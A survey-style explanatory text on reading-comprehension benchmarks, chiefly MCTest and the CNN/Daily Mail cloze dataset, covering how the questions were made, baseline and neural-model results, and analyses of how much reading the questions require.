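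A model trained without any questions scored 59.5% on MC500. It had learned to pick an option that suited the story, and that was enough to equal the original word matcher. It was given the questions at test time, however, so this does not prove that 59.5% of them can be answered without using the question text.

MCTest does better in the other rows than Si and colleagues' general conclusions suggest. Scrambling the training stories lowered the score by more than 18 points on MC500, compared with about one point on MCScript. When BERT was trained without the stories, it scored less than four points higher than always choosing the longest option would. The answer options in MCTest therefore seem to contain few clues to the correct answer, although 1,200 training questions may have been too few for BERT to learn the clues that are there.

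### From 71% to 97%

Later systems learned mostly from data outside MCTest. In *MMM*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2019) started with RoBERTa, which has the same basic design as BERT but more thorough preliminary training. They trained it first to judge whether one sentence implies another, then on MCTest together with RACE, a collection of nearly 100,000 questions from English exams in China. The resulting model scored 97.1% on MC160 and 95.3% on MC500. Richardson and colleagues' human raters had scored 97.7% and 96.9%, so the gap was one or two questions on MC160 and about ten on MC500.

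In experiments with a smaller model, leaving the RACE exam questions out of training lowered accuracy on the MC160 development questions from 86.7% to 72.5%. RACE helped less on MC500, which has about four times as many training questions as MC160.

Results from training on MCTest alone were erratic. With the same large version of BERT, Si and colleagues scored 74.7% on MC160 and 69.3% on MC500, but Jin and colleagues later scored lower on MC160 (65.0%) than on MC500 (75.2%).

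*Learning to Select from Multiple Options* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2022) reports similar trouble with RoBERTa. When the model evaluated each option separately, with no other task to learn from, it scored only 63.67% on MC500, about the same as the 2013 combination of word matching and entailment. Evaluating the options together raised this to 82.50%. The best system, also trained on a large entailment dataset, reached 91.67% on MC500 and 92.50% on MC160. Du and colleagues called these scores a new best, but Jin and colleagues' were higher.

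Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi (2022), in *UnifiedQA-v2*, trained one model on 20 question-answering datasets, including MCTest, and reported 95.6% accuracy on MCTest's 320 development questions. The previous version, trained on eight datasets, scored 95.0%, a difference of about two questions. Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020), in *UnifiedQA*, had calculated a margin of error of 3.4 points for the same 320 questions at an accuracy of 86.5%. Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi could not tell whether the gains across their 20 datasets came from progress in understanding language or from memorising common questions that exploit weaknesses in the tests.

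### A varied test that was too small

The best argument for MCTest is the range of its questions. They ask about reasons, quantities, the order of events and things that didn't happen, and Jin and colleagues calculated that 45.3% of the answers are not snippets of the story. No single trick can get all of these questions right. Between 2013 and 2016, five teams using quite different methods improved on the best original baseline by less than eight points, and the leading system was still 26 points below the human raters. A score of 90% in that period would have been strong evidence that a system was doing more than matching words.

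No system scored near 90%, and scores up to 71% are much harder to interpret. Simple word overlap accounted for most of the correct answers, and improvements came largely from better word matching. A researcher who added a method for counting could have gained at most a few points on the 43 number questions in the MC500 test, and might not have been able to tell the gain from chance.

The lack of training data also distorted the comparison between methods. Trischler and colleagues reported that the Attentive Reader, a neural network Hermann and colleagues had designed for news articles, scored 41.9% on MC500, and two other neural systems scored 45.6% and 52.9%. All three scored below the plain sliding window. These results are poor evidence of how well such networks could read, because the networks had hundreds of thousands of parameters and only a few hundred stories to learn from. Trischler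 and colleagues' own network did not learn at all until they chose starting values that made it do simple word matching.

Pretraining on other text later removed much of this obstacle. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa without RACE or the entailment data and still got 90.5% on MC500. By then researchers were also including MCTest in larger training sets. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), for example, uses it in a set of 122,000 examples for teaching language models to answer multiple-choice questions.

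## How were a million questions made from CNN and Daily Mail articles?

At MC500's price of about a dollar a question, a million questions would have cost about a million dollars. Hermann and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, instead used the bullet points that CNN and the Daily Mail had already written for their online articles. Removing a name from a bullet point turned it into a cloze question with that name as the answer.

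The idea came from research on automatic summarisation. Hermann and colleagues credit two papers, one of them co-written by Christopher Burges of the MCTest team.

A question is only good if its bullet point rewords the article. If the bullet point copied a sentence, a program could find that sentence and read off the missing name. Hermann and colleagues wrote that the bullet points "do not simply copy sentences from the documents". Kočiský (2017), a member of the team, later weakened this claim in *Deep Learning for Reading and Understanding Language*, a doctoral thesis that reuses much of the paper's text, by writing that it was true of "some of" the bullet points.

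### From a bullet point to a question

The example Hermann and colleagues print is from the Daily Mail questions. In March 2015 the BBC dropped Jeremy Clarkson, the presenter of the car programme *Top Gear*, after he attacked a producer. The article begins "The BBC producer allegedly struck by Jeremy Clarkson will not press charges". Its next sentence reports an internal investigation and names the producer, Oisin Tymon. One of the bullet points, with Tymon's name removed, became this question:

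> Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says.

Several steps turned the article and the bullet point into a test item.

The team collected about 93,000 CNN articles from April 2007 to April 2015 and 220,000 Daily Mail articles from June 2010 to April 2015. They left out articles longer than 2,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks).

Software marked the named entities in the text (people, places, organisations and other things with names). In the two sentences about Clarkson, it marked "BBC", "Jeremy Clarkson", "Top Gear", "British" and "Oisin Tymon".

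A second program resolved coreference, linking "Jeremy Clarkson" in the first sentence with "Clarkson" in the second so that they would count as one person.

Each entity's name was then replaced with an arbitrary code, which was the same in the article and the question. The article now begins "the ent381 producer allegedly struck by ent212 will not press charges", the question ends "against ent212, his lawyer says", and the answer is ent193.

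Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) write in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* that every expression linked to a name received that name's code. The Clarkson item does not quite fit this description, because "he" and "his" remain, and "the British broadcaster", meaning the BBC, became "the ent180 broadcaster", where ent180 stands only for "British". A reader still has to resolve some coreference.

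Hermann and colleagues used the codes to stop systems from answering from general knowledge. Their example is the Daily Mail headline "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X". A language model trained on enough Daily Mail text would fill in "cancer" without using the article. Likewise, somebody who followed the news in 2015 could name Clarkson's producer, but nobody can tell who ent193 is without reading the article.

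The codes change at random every time a system loads an item, so Tymon might be ent193 on one pass and ent40 on the next. If Clarkson were ent212 in every article, a neural network could learn facts about ent212 just as it could about Clarkson. Giving each article its own fixed codes wouldn't solve the problem, because a network goes through its training items many times and could memorise that the answer to a particular item is ent193. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) stress in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* that the shuffling has to continue during testing.

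A bullet point sometimes contains a name that is not in the article. If that name was the answer to a question, the team discarded the question, because a reader who could choose only from the codes in the article could not have found it.

The program removed one name at a time, so a bullet point with two names could produce two questions. The Clarkson bullet point could also have become "Producer Oisin Tymon will not press charges against X". On average, each article produced slightly more than four questions.

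Hermann and colleagues concluded that a system could now answer only by using the article, and that the score therefore "truly measures reading comprehension capability". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because an article can also contain shortcuts.

### How large the collection was

| | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 380,298 | 879,450 |
| Validation questions | 3,924 | 64,835 |
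| Test questions | 3,198 | 53,182 |
| Training articles | 90,266 | 196,961 |
| Average article length | 762 tokens | 813 tokens |
| Average question length | 12.5 tokens | 14.3 tokens |
| Average number of entities in an article | 26.4 | 26.5 |
| Different words in the collection | 118,497 | 208,045 |

The averages are for the training articles, which are three to four times as long as an MCTest story. The team split the articles by date. The validation questions, which researchers use to adjust their systems, come from March 2015 and the test questions from April 2015, so a system is tested on later news than it was trained on.

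At 63% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points on the CNN test questions and 0.4 on the Daily Mail ones, compared with nearly 4 points on MC500. The true margins are somewhat wider because several questions share an article.

DeepMind publicly released *rc data*, a script that downloads the articles from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and rebuilds the questions. Each question file includes a key to the codes, so anyone can put the names back. The archive was unreliable and hard to reach from some parts of the world, so Kyunghyun Cho, a researcher at New York University, posted a ready-made copy of the dataset.

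### Counting names

Picking the most frequent name in the article correctly answers 33.2% of the CNN test questions because news stories tend to repeat the names of the people they are about, and bullet points tend to mention those people.

A second baseline ignores any name in the question and picks the most frequent of the other names in the article. It scores 39.3%. In the two printed sentences about Clarkson, Clarkson and the BBC appear twice each, and everyone and everything else appears once. Clarkson is in the question, so the program picks the BBC, which is wrong.

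In the CNN validation set, the right answer is one of the article's five most frequent names 70.6% of the time, and one of the ten most frequent 85.1% of the time.

### Why did counting distances beat a parser?

Hermann and colleagues also tried a traditional approach that analyses sentences. A frame-semantic parser is a program that works out who did what to whom. From "Kim loves Suse" it extracts a triple consisting of Kim, the verb "love" and Suse. The team ran the parser on the article and the question, using the original names because it needed them, and then looked for a matching triple with a series of increasingly loose rules:

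- If the question is "X loves Suse", the strictest rule looks for somebody who loves Suse.
- A looser rule lets the two people change places, so that "Suse met Tom" answers "X met Suse".
- Another ignores the verb, so that "Tom loves candy" answers "X likes candy".
- If no rule applies, the program picks the most frequent name that isn't in the question.

The grammatical analysis added almost nothing to this system's accuracy. The system scored 40.2% on the CNN test questions, less than a point above its fallback method of counting names. On the validation questions it scored 36.3%, slightly below the 36.6% for counting names alone.

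The word-distance method did much better, with 50.9%, although it uses no grammar. It tries each name in the article as the answer by lining up the question with the article so that X falls on that name. It then measures how far each of the other question words is from its nearest occurrence in the article. Short distances mean that the article has similar wording around that name.

Hermann and colleagues describe the method only in words, but it can be written as a formula. Let $p$ be the position of X in the question and $k$ the position of the candidate name in the article. The question word $q_i$ then lands on position $k + i - p$, and the candidate's total penalty is

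$$D(k) = \sum_{i \neq p} \min\Bigl(8,\; \min_{j:\, c_j = q_i} \bigl| j - (k + i - p) \bigr| \Bigr),$$

where $c_j$ is the $j$-th word of the article. The lowest total wins. No single word can add more than 8, a limit the team chose using the validation questions, so a word that is missing from the article costs no more than one that is 8 places away. Two expressions also count as a match if the coreference program has linked them.

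Hermann and colleagues had expected the parser to do better than the word-distance method. It didn't, partly because it missed many of the relations in the text, a problem made worse by the clipped language of the bullet points. In their example question, "Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown", the parser found neither the friendship nor the management. The word-distance method could match the question to the article's phrase "he is good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson" because the two share many words.

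They also thought the parser did poorly because answering most questions takes more than one sentence of the article. Chen and colleagues later disputed this and considered the parser a poor representative of traditional methods. Its score is therefore weak evidence that such methods could not do the task.

Daily Mail bullet points share even more wording with their articles than CNN's do. The word-distance method scored 55.5% on the Daily Mail questions, nearly five points more than on CNN's, even though counting names worked less well on the Daily Mail set.

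The method fails on the Clarkson item, at least on the two sentences in the paper. Counting only exact matches and ignoring punctuation, the penalties are:

| Candidate | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| ent212 (Jeremy Clarkson) | 21 |
| ent381 (BBC) | 50 |
| ent153 (Top Gear) | 61 |
| **ent193 (Oisin Tymon, correct)** | 72 |
| ent180 (British) | 79 |

In the article, Clarkson's name comes just before "will not press charges against", exactly where X stands in the question, so those five words add nothing to his penalty. But the person who won't press charges is the producer he allegedly struck. Tymon is named in the next sentence, where the only question word near his name is "producer". Even a program that ruled out Clarkson because he is in the question would choose the BBC. To answer correctly, a reader has to work out that the producer in the first sentence is the Oisin Tymon named in the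 second.

### The Attentive Reader

The team was mainly interested in neural networks. Their simplest, the Deep LSTM Reader, processes the question and the article as a single sequence. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network processes one word at a time, updating a vector that represents the text so far. The final vector has a fixed size but must hold all the information the network needs from an article that may be 2,000 tokens long.

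The Attentive Reader avoids this bottleneck by keeping a vector for every word of the article and using the question to decide which ones matter.

**Encode.** One LSTM goes through the article from the beginning and another from the end. Joining their outputs at word $t$ gives a vector

$$y_t = \overrightarrow{y_t} \,\|\, \overleftarrow{y_t},$$

where $\|$ means that one list of numbers follows the other. In the version the team tested, each LSTM produces 256 numbers for a word, so $y_t$ has 512. Because the two networks arrive from opposite sides, the vector for ent193 can reflect both the word "producer" before it and the attack described after it.

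Another pair of LSTMs encodes the question. The network joins the forward output at the last question word to the backward output at the first, so each half of the resulting vector, $u$, covers the whole question.

**Weight.** The network compares each word of the article with the question and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$m_t = \tanh(W_1 y_t + W_2 u), \qquad s_t = \frac{\exp(w^\top m_t)}{\sum_k \exp(w^\top m_k)}.$$

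The network learns the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the vector $w$ in training, and $\tanh$ maps every value into the range from −1 to 1. The product $w^\top m_t$ is a relevance score for word $t$. If an article had three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the network's attention weights for them would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

**Sum.** The network multiplies each word's vector by its weight and adds up the results:

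$$r = \sum_t s_t \, y_t.$$

The vector $r$ represents the article as seen from the question. It consists mostly of the few words with large weights.

**Predict.** The network combines $r$ with the question and gives every word $a$ in the vocabulary $V$ a probability of being the answer:

$$g = \tanh(W_3 r + W_4 u), \qquad p(a \mid c, q) = \frac{\exp(W_a\, g)}{\sum_{b \in V} \exp(W_b\, g)}.$$

Here $W_a$ is a row of learned numbers for the word $a$. The vocabulary includes ordinary words as well as codes, so the network has to learn from the training questions that the answer is always a code. Because the codes are shuffled, it can't learn anything about Tymon from the code ent193 and can only learn to recognise which code the weighted sum contains.

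During training, the network adjusts all these numbers to make the right answers more probable. Nobody marks the relevant sentence in the article, so the network has to learn useful weights from the answers alone.

### How much did attention contribute?

| Method | CNN test | Daily Mail test |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent name | 33.2% | 25.5% |
| Most frequent name not in the question | 39.3% | 32.8% |
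| Frame-semantic parser | 40.2% | 35.5% |
| Word distance | 50.9% | 55.5% |
| Uniform Reader | 39.4% | 34.4% |
| Deep LSTM Reader | 57.0% | 62.2% |
| Attentive Reader | 63.0% | 69.0% |
| Impatient Reader | 63.8% | 68.0% |

The Uniform Reader is the Attentive Reader with all the $m_t$ set equal, so $r$ is the unweighted average of hundreds of word vectors. This reduced accuracy on CNN from 63.0% to 39.4%, almost exactly the score for picking the most frequent name that isn't in the question. The scores may be close because a name that occurs often makes up more of the average.

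Attention was therefore essential to this network, but the gap of nearly 24 points overstates how much attention helps in general. The Deep LSTM Reader, which also has no attention, scored 57.0%. The Attentive Reader beat it by 6 points on CNN and about 7 on the Daily Mail.

The Impatient Reader rereads the article after each word of the question. It did slightly better than the Attentive Reader on CNN and slightly worse on the Daily Mail.

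Hermann and colleagues also plotted the network's attention weights over the articles. In one article, a sailor "was killed in a parachute accident", and the text later gives his name after "he was identified". The network correctly named the "deceased sailor" the question asked about. They took this as a sign that it could connect "killed" with "deceased" and "he" with the sailor, but acknowledged that it also used rough clues, such as how close a name was to words from the question. The word-distance method uses the same kind of clue and answers half of the CNN questions by itself. The Attentive Reader's 12-point lead over that method is therefore a better measure of what the network had learned than its lead over chance.

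### Why the size mattered

The Attentive Reader scored only 41.9% on MC500, but with 380,298 training questions from CNN, it beat every hand-written method that Hermann and colleagues tried. Kočiský describes the collection as the first large enough to train deep networks to read, and Seo and colleagues also credit CNN/Daily Mail and the Children's Book Test with making this possible.

Scores then rose quickly. By mid-2017, the best single network had reached 77.9% on CNN and 80.9% on the Daily Mail, according to Kočiský's survey of later work. Seo and colleagues built a network for SQuAD and changed little more than its output layer to use it on the news questions. It scored 76.9% on CNN and 79.6% on the Daily Mail, better than any earlier single network.

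Some of these gains came from considering only the names in the article as answers, or from favouring names that appear early in it. Such changes suit cloze questions about names, but Kočiský warned that they might not bring a system closer to understanding language. He later helped build NarrativeQA, a set of questions about whole books and film scripts. The question writers saw only a plot summary and had to use their own words.

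### A second life in summarisation

The bullet points soon went back to their original use as summaries. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, changed the script to keep all of an article's bullet points intact and in order, which gave them 286,817 training articles with summaries of about 53 words each. They kept the codes that stood in for names, but See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, used the original names. See and colleagues also found that an article's first three sentences matched the bullet points slightly better than their network's summaries did.

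Bullet points do not make very good summaries when they are run together as a paragraph. In Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, human raters preferred most systems' summaries to the joined bullet points. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) uses summaries written by language models as the standard instead of those supplied with its news datasets. The collection is still in use, however. *BLooP* (2026) tests language models on 11,490 of its articles, the same number as in the 2015 test set.

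## What does it take to answer a CNN/Daily Mail question?

Hermann and colleagues treated a good score on their questions as a measure of comprehension. In 2016 Chen and colleagues, at Stanford University, examined how much comprehension the questions required. They built two simple systems and then read 100 of the questions themselves. They concluded that a person could not confidently answer about a quarter of the questions, and that nearly all the rest required only one sentence of the article.

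### A classifier with eight features

The first system is a conventional classifier. It describes each name $e$ in the article by a list of features, $f(e)$, and learns weights $\theta$ that should give the right answer $a$ a higher score than any other name:

$$\theta^\top f(a) > \theta^\top f(e) \quad \text{for every other name } e \text{ in the article.}$$

The formula is a weighted sum, but in practice Chen and colleagues trained a collection of small decision trees, which can also use features in combination.

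They then removed each feature in turn and measured accuracy on the CNN validation questions. With all eight features it was 67.1%.

| Feature | What it records about a name | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| In the passage | Whether the name occurs in the article | 67.1% |
| In the question | Whether the name occurs in the question | 67.0% |
| Frequency | How often the name occurs in the article | 63.7% |
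| Position | Where the name first occurs | 65.9% |
| N-gram match | Whether the one or two words on either side of the name are the same as those beside the placeholder | 60.5% |
| Word distance | How close the question's other words are to the name, on average | 65.4% |
| Sentence co-occurrence | Whether the name shares a sentence with a verb or another name from the question | 66.0% |
| Dependency match | Whether the name has the same grammatical link to the same word as the placeholder has | 65.6% |

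On the CNN test questions, the classifier scored 67.9%. The best single neural network before it, Hill and colleagues' memory network, scored 66.8%, although several of these networks combined reached 69.4%. On the Daily Mail questions, the classifier scored 68.3%, slightly below the Attentive Reader's 69.0%.

The most important feature compares only a word or two on each side of a name, and the second most important counts how often the name occurs. The only feature that uses grammatical analysis added 1.5 points.

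However, removing a feature shows only what it adds to the other seven. Hermann and colleagues' version of word distance answered half of the validation questions by itself, but word distance seems to matter little here, presumably because the n-gram feature helps with many of the same questions. The first feature in the table could not have helped, because every candidate is in the article by construction.

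The Clarkson question from the Daily Mail, on which the word-distance method failed, shows how such features can work together. The question begins "producer X will not press charges". In the two printed sentences of the article, only two names share a neighbouring word with X: Clarkson, which comes before "will not", and Oisin Tymon, which comes after "producer". Clarkson is already in the question, so a classifier that has learned to avoid such names could pick Tymon, the right answer, without working out who hit whom.

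### A simpler reader that scored higher

The second system is a simplified Attentive Reader. It uses the same kind of vectors, $y_t$ for each word of the article and $u$ for the question, but Chen and colleagues made three changes to the original model.

The original network computes a word's relevance score as $w^\top \tanh(W_1 y_t + W_2 u)$. The new one uses a bilinear term:

$$s_t = \frac{\exp(u^\top W y_t)}{\sum_k \exp(u^\top W y_k)}.$$

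The two versions differ in how the question affects the weights. The original adds the question to each word and applies a $\tanh$. Without the $\tanh$, the question would contribute the same amount, $w^\top W_2 u$, to every word's score, and that amount would cancel out when the scores became weights. The question therefore affects the weights only because $\tanh$ is nonlinear. The bilinear version multiplies the question by each word, using a learned matrix $W$ that determines which aspects of the question should go with which aspects of the word.

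The other two changes are simplifications. The network predicts the answer directly from the weighted sum of the article, without mixing in the question again, and it chooses only among names that occur in the article. Chen and colleagues thought only the bilinear term made an important difference.

The new reader scored 72.7% on CNN and 76.0% on the Daily Mail, about ten and seven points more than the original. Chen and colleagues raised the scores by a little under a point by renumbering the codes in order of appearance.

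They did not report a separate score for each change, so the bilinear term may not account for all of the improvement. Their network also started from word vectors that other researchers had trained on a large outside collection of text. Trischler, Ye and colleagues (2016), in *Natural Language Comprehension with the EpiReader*, pointed this out when comparing that network with their own, which started from random vectors. When Dhingra, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension*, replaced pretrained vectors with vectors trained only on the dataset, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 62.5%. This experiment used Who-did-What, a set of news questions about a third the size of CNN's, where pretrained vectors probably help more.

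### One hundred questions read by hand

Chen and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the CNN validation set and sorted them into six categories. If a question fitted more than one, they put it in the earliest.

| Category | Questions | Classifier correct | Neural reader correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clue | 19 | 14 | 17 |
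| Several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coreference error | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **100** | **66** | **74** |

In an exact match, the words around the placeholder also surround the answer in the article. In one question, an expert says "it's clear @entity0 is leaning toward X", where X is the placeholder. The article quotes the expert as saying "it's clear @entity0 is leaning toward @entity60". A reader can copy the answer, @entity60, without knowing what either code stands for.

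A question that paraphrases the article takes more work to answer. One example is "X says he understands why @entity0 won't play at his tournament". The information is all in one sentence of the article, where @entity3 writes on his event's website that @entity0 "called me personally" to say he wouldn't be playing there. The reader has to recognise that the event is the tournament and that the person who took the call is its host.

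With a partial clue, no sentence matches the whole question, but something in the article points to the answer. One question asks for the title of a book by @entity2 that has become a television film. The answer is @entity11, and the clue is a sentence that doesn't mention a film, in which @entity2 "professed that his @entity11 is not a religious book".

The last category contains questions that Chen and colleagues thought a person could not answer with confidence. One is "pilot error and snow were reasons stated for X plane crash". The article reports that a small aircraft crashed with three people on board, and uses codes in place of their names and those of several nearby places. People might name the crash after any of the passengers or one of the places.

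The two systems differed mainly on paraphrases, where the neural reader got seven more questions right. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that neural networks are better at recognising the same meaning in different words. That is probably true, but a difference of seven questions is weak evidence for it.

### How firm is the ceiling?

If a reader can't answer the 25 questions in the last two categories, 75 are left, of which the neural reader got 70 right and the classifier 60. Chen and colleagues concluded that the neural reader was already close to the best possible result on clear questions that can be answered from one sentence, and that more sophisticated language understanding would improve results on this dataset very little.

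The neural reader also answered 4 of the other 25 questions correctly. A system that matched this and answered all 75 correctly would score 79%, so 75% was not a strict limit. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a model could sometimes guess correctly.

Trischler and colleagues argued that a good model should do better than blind guessing even when the answer is uncertain, because some names are more plausible than others. They suggested that such a model might answer one in three of these questions correctly, instead of one in ten. On Chen and colleagues' figures, that would raise the accuracy ceiling from 77.5% to about 83%.

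Results from the Attention Sum Reader give some support for this. Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues (2016) introduced this network in *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network*. It adds up the attention on every occurrence of a name and picks the name with the highest total. According to Trischler and colleagues, the right answer was among its five most probable candidates on about 95% of the test questions. If 25 in every 100 questions are unanswerable, the right answer would still be in the top five for 20 of those 25, even if they included all the misses.

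Some questions in the "coreference error" category also look answerable, although Chen and colleagues label them "not answerable". In their example question, a rapper, X, is disgusted and cancels an upcoming show for @entity280. In the article, a hip-hop star, @entity246, was cancelling an upcoming show for @entity249. The software had failed to link @entity280 and @entity249, which stand for the same group. Most people would still choose @entity246, because a rapper is a hip-hop star and a show is cancelled in both the question and the article.

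Other questions have no single right answer. Hermann and colleagues had already described ambiguous questions as "a fairly common phenomenon" in an appendix to their paper. In one, a car bomb goes off near a police vehicle in X. The Attentive Reader chose the province, but the answer key has the city. In another case, the network's answer referred to the right person but was marked wrong because the software had given "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge" different codes.

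The estimate of 25% also comes from a single sample of 100 CNN questions, which Chen and colleagues labelled themselves. They did not report a second set of labels, test other people on the questions, or sample the Daily Mail. From sampling error alone, the true share of unanswerable questions could be anywhere from roughly 17% to 34%, which would put the accuracy ceiling between 66% and 83%, not counting lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues did publish the file name and category of each question, so anyone can check their judgements.

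Later papers treated the estimate as a human score. Trischler and colleagues described their 74.0% on CNN as close to expected human performance, and the paper that introduced *NewsQA* states that the strongest systems nearly matched humans. *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (2020) lists human performance on CNN as "0.75+", next to two people's score of 84 out of 100 on Who-did-What. The CNN figure apparently comes from the same 100-question estimate, which was made by judging whether each question was answerable, not by having people answer it.

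### One sentence or several?

Hermann and colleagues wrote that answering most questions required several sentences of the article, but they gave no count. Chen and colleagues found two such questions in a sample of 100. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is between about 1% and 7%, so chance cannot explain the disagreement.

Part of it may come from how Chen and colleagues sorted the questions. They put the single-sentence categories first, so a question counts as "partial clue" if one sentence contains a good enough clue, even if a careful reader would want a second sentence to be sure.

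The NewsQA paper used similar categories but the opposite rule for doubtful cases, which it put in the harder category. It labelled 1,000 questions each from NewsQA and SQuAD, and found that 20.7% of the NewsQA questions and 11.9% of the SQuAD questions required information from several sentences. Each sample is ten times as large as the CNN one, but the percentages are not directly comparable with the 2% for CNN because the rules differ.

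The coreference program had also made some of the connections between sentences in advance, which Chen and colleagues acknowledged was a great help to systems.

*A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* gives an example of a question that needs several sentences, but it is still fairly simple. In the question, somebody says of X, the missing name, that "he's doing a his-and-her duet all by himself". The article has the same words, and the sentence before them names @entity17 as a performer. The reader only has to connect "he" with that name.

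Experiments with systems that process only a little of the article at a time are better evidence than the hand count. Hill and colleagues' memory network scored 66.8% using only the five words centred on each name and the five centred on the placeholder. Seo and colleagues' network scored 76.9% by separately encoding 19-word windows, one around each occurrence of a name. Each window was shorter than the average CNN sentence of about 24 words. The network could add up the evidence for a name from different windows, but it never processed the article as continuous text.

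### Later systems and the predicted limit

Chen and colleagues' prediction about the scores largely held for about a year. Dhingra, Liu and colleagues reached 77.9% on CNN with the Gated-Attention Reader, which processes the article three times and uses the question to filter its representation of each word. A combination of five of Chen and colleagues' networks had already scored 77.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

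Dhingra, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Linguistic Knowledge as Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added direct links between occurrences of the same code, so that information about a person could pass from one mention to the next. The links raised a basic network's accuracy from 70.4% to 72.9%, but the Gated-Attention Reader's only from 77.9% to 78.6%. Dhingra and colleagues called the second gain impressive because the earlier estimate had left so little room for improvement, but it amounts to about 22 questions out of 3,198, which could be chance.

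Pretrained language models scored much higher. For *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained 20 systems on 100,000 of the CNN questions, about a quarter of the full training set. They kept the codes but made the task harder by not giving the systems a list of candidate answers. The large version of RoBERTa scored 86.8%.

| System | Year | CNN | Daily Mail |
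|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive Reader | 2015 | 63.0% | 69.0% |
| Classifier with eight features | 2016 | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Attention Sum Reader | 2016 | 69.5% | 73.9% |
| Chen and colleagues' reader | 2016 | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| EpiReader | 2016 | 74.0% | Not reported |
| Seo and colleagues' network | 2016 | 76.9% | 79.6% |
| Gated-Attention Reader | 2016 | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| The same with links between mentions | 2017 | 78.6% | Not reported |
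| BERT, large | 2021 | 82.5% | Not reported |
| ALBERT, largest version | 2021 | 86.0% | Not reported |
| RoBERTa, large | 2021 | 86.8% | Not reported |

The predicted ceiling was therefore too low. If 25% of the questions were unanswerable, RoBERTa must have got nearly half of them right, even if it got all the others right. If the share was 17%, the lowest that fits the sample, it must still have got more than a fifth of them right. Many of the questions that Chen and colleagues judged unanswerable must have contained usable clues, as the one about the rapper does.

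Better guessing and better reading may each account for some of the gain. Pretraining could also have helped a model recognise a news story even with the names replaced by codes. Liu and colleagues were studying whether different tests rank systems in the same order, and their overall scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

Chen and colleagues had stronger evidence that the questions required little reading. A system can score in the high seventies by finding the right sentence and recognising a paraphrase. They compared this to relation extraction, the task of pulling facts out of single sentences.

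### A place to train

Chen and colleagues called the dataset valuable for training statistical models, even though it was noisy and its questions required only simple reasoning. They suggested using the news questions, and the models trained on them, to help with harder tasks that have few human-made examples.

Liu and colleagues' results support a related use, choosing between designs. The Kendall correlation between their 20 systems' rankings on CNN and on SQuAD was 0.82. If there are no ties, this means that the two benchmarks rank about 91% of pairs of systems in the same order. The figure is about 94% for SQuAD and NewsQA, which both have questions written by people.

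Two versions of a single system accounted for most of the disagreement over CNN. Liu and colleagues suspected that the system's handling of the text was too specific to SQuAD. But they trained every system from scratch for each test, so the correlation does not show whether training on CNN questions would help a model answer harder ones, as Chen and colleagues had hoped.

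## What did replacing names with codes fix, and what did it damage?

Hermann and colleagues replaced names with codes because a language model can complete a headline such as "beat breast X" without using the article. The answer is "cancer", as it is in two more of their Daily Mail examples, "Could Saccharin help beat X?" and "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?", because the newspaper so often writes about curing it.

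They also thought the codes might make comparisons between neural networks and older methods fairer. Neural networks learn which words tend to go together as they train, and it was unclear how much of their success on other tasks came from this.

Replacing names with codes made it much harder for the systems of 2015 to answer from outside knowledge. But the score was still not the true measure of comprehension that Hermann and colleagues had claimed, because the codes left other shortcuts open and removed information that a good reader would use.

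### How large was the shortcut?

Hermann and colleagues did not report how well a language model answers their questions when the original names are kept, so the size of the problem they were solving is unknown. The best available estimate comes from Who-did-What, a later set of news questions about people. Each question is the first sentence of a news article with one person's name removed, and the passage is a different article about the same events. The reader picks from a list of two to five people, and random guessing is right 32% of the time.

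*Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* gives the scores of four cheap methods on the questions as first collected:

| Method | Accuracy | Would codes stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the person the passage names most often | 61% | No |
| Choose the person the passage names first | 60% | No |
| Choose the name a simple language model finds most likely in the question | 53% | Yes |
| Choose the most common surname in a large news collection | 43% | Yes |

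The language model bases its choice on sequences of up to five words and uses the passage only for the list of people. It still scored 21 points above chance, so Hermann and colleagues were right to worry. But counting names or taking the first one worked even better, and codes don't prevent either.

Who-did-What dealt with all four methods by removing questions that they answered correctly. This cut 49.9% of the questions and brought every method's accuracy down to 32% or 33%. Who-did-What could then keep the real names, so parsers could process ordinary text and systems could draw on outside knowledge.

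### The Children's Book Test with codes

Hill and colleagues kept the original words in the Children's Book Test to encourage "models that can apply background knowledge" as well as information from the story. In an appendix, they tested the effect of using codes instead. They replaced every mention of a question's ten candidates with codes, in both the training and test questions, and retrained their best memory network.

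| Missing word | Original words | Codes | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 66.6% | 58.1% | 8.5 |
| Common noun | 63.0% | 47.3% | 15.7 |
| Verb | 69.0% | 47.4% | 21.6 |
| Preposition | 70.3% | 52.2% | 18.1 |

Accuracy fell least on names. Even with codes, the network did better on names than any of the conventional language models Hill and colleagues ran on the original text, none of which reached 44%. Most of its success with names therefore came from the story rather than the names themselves.

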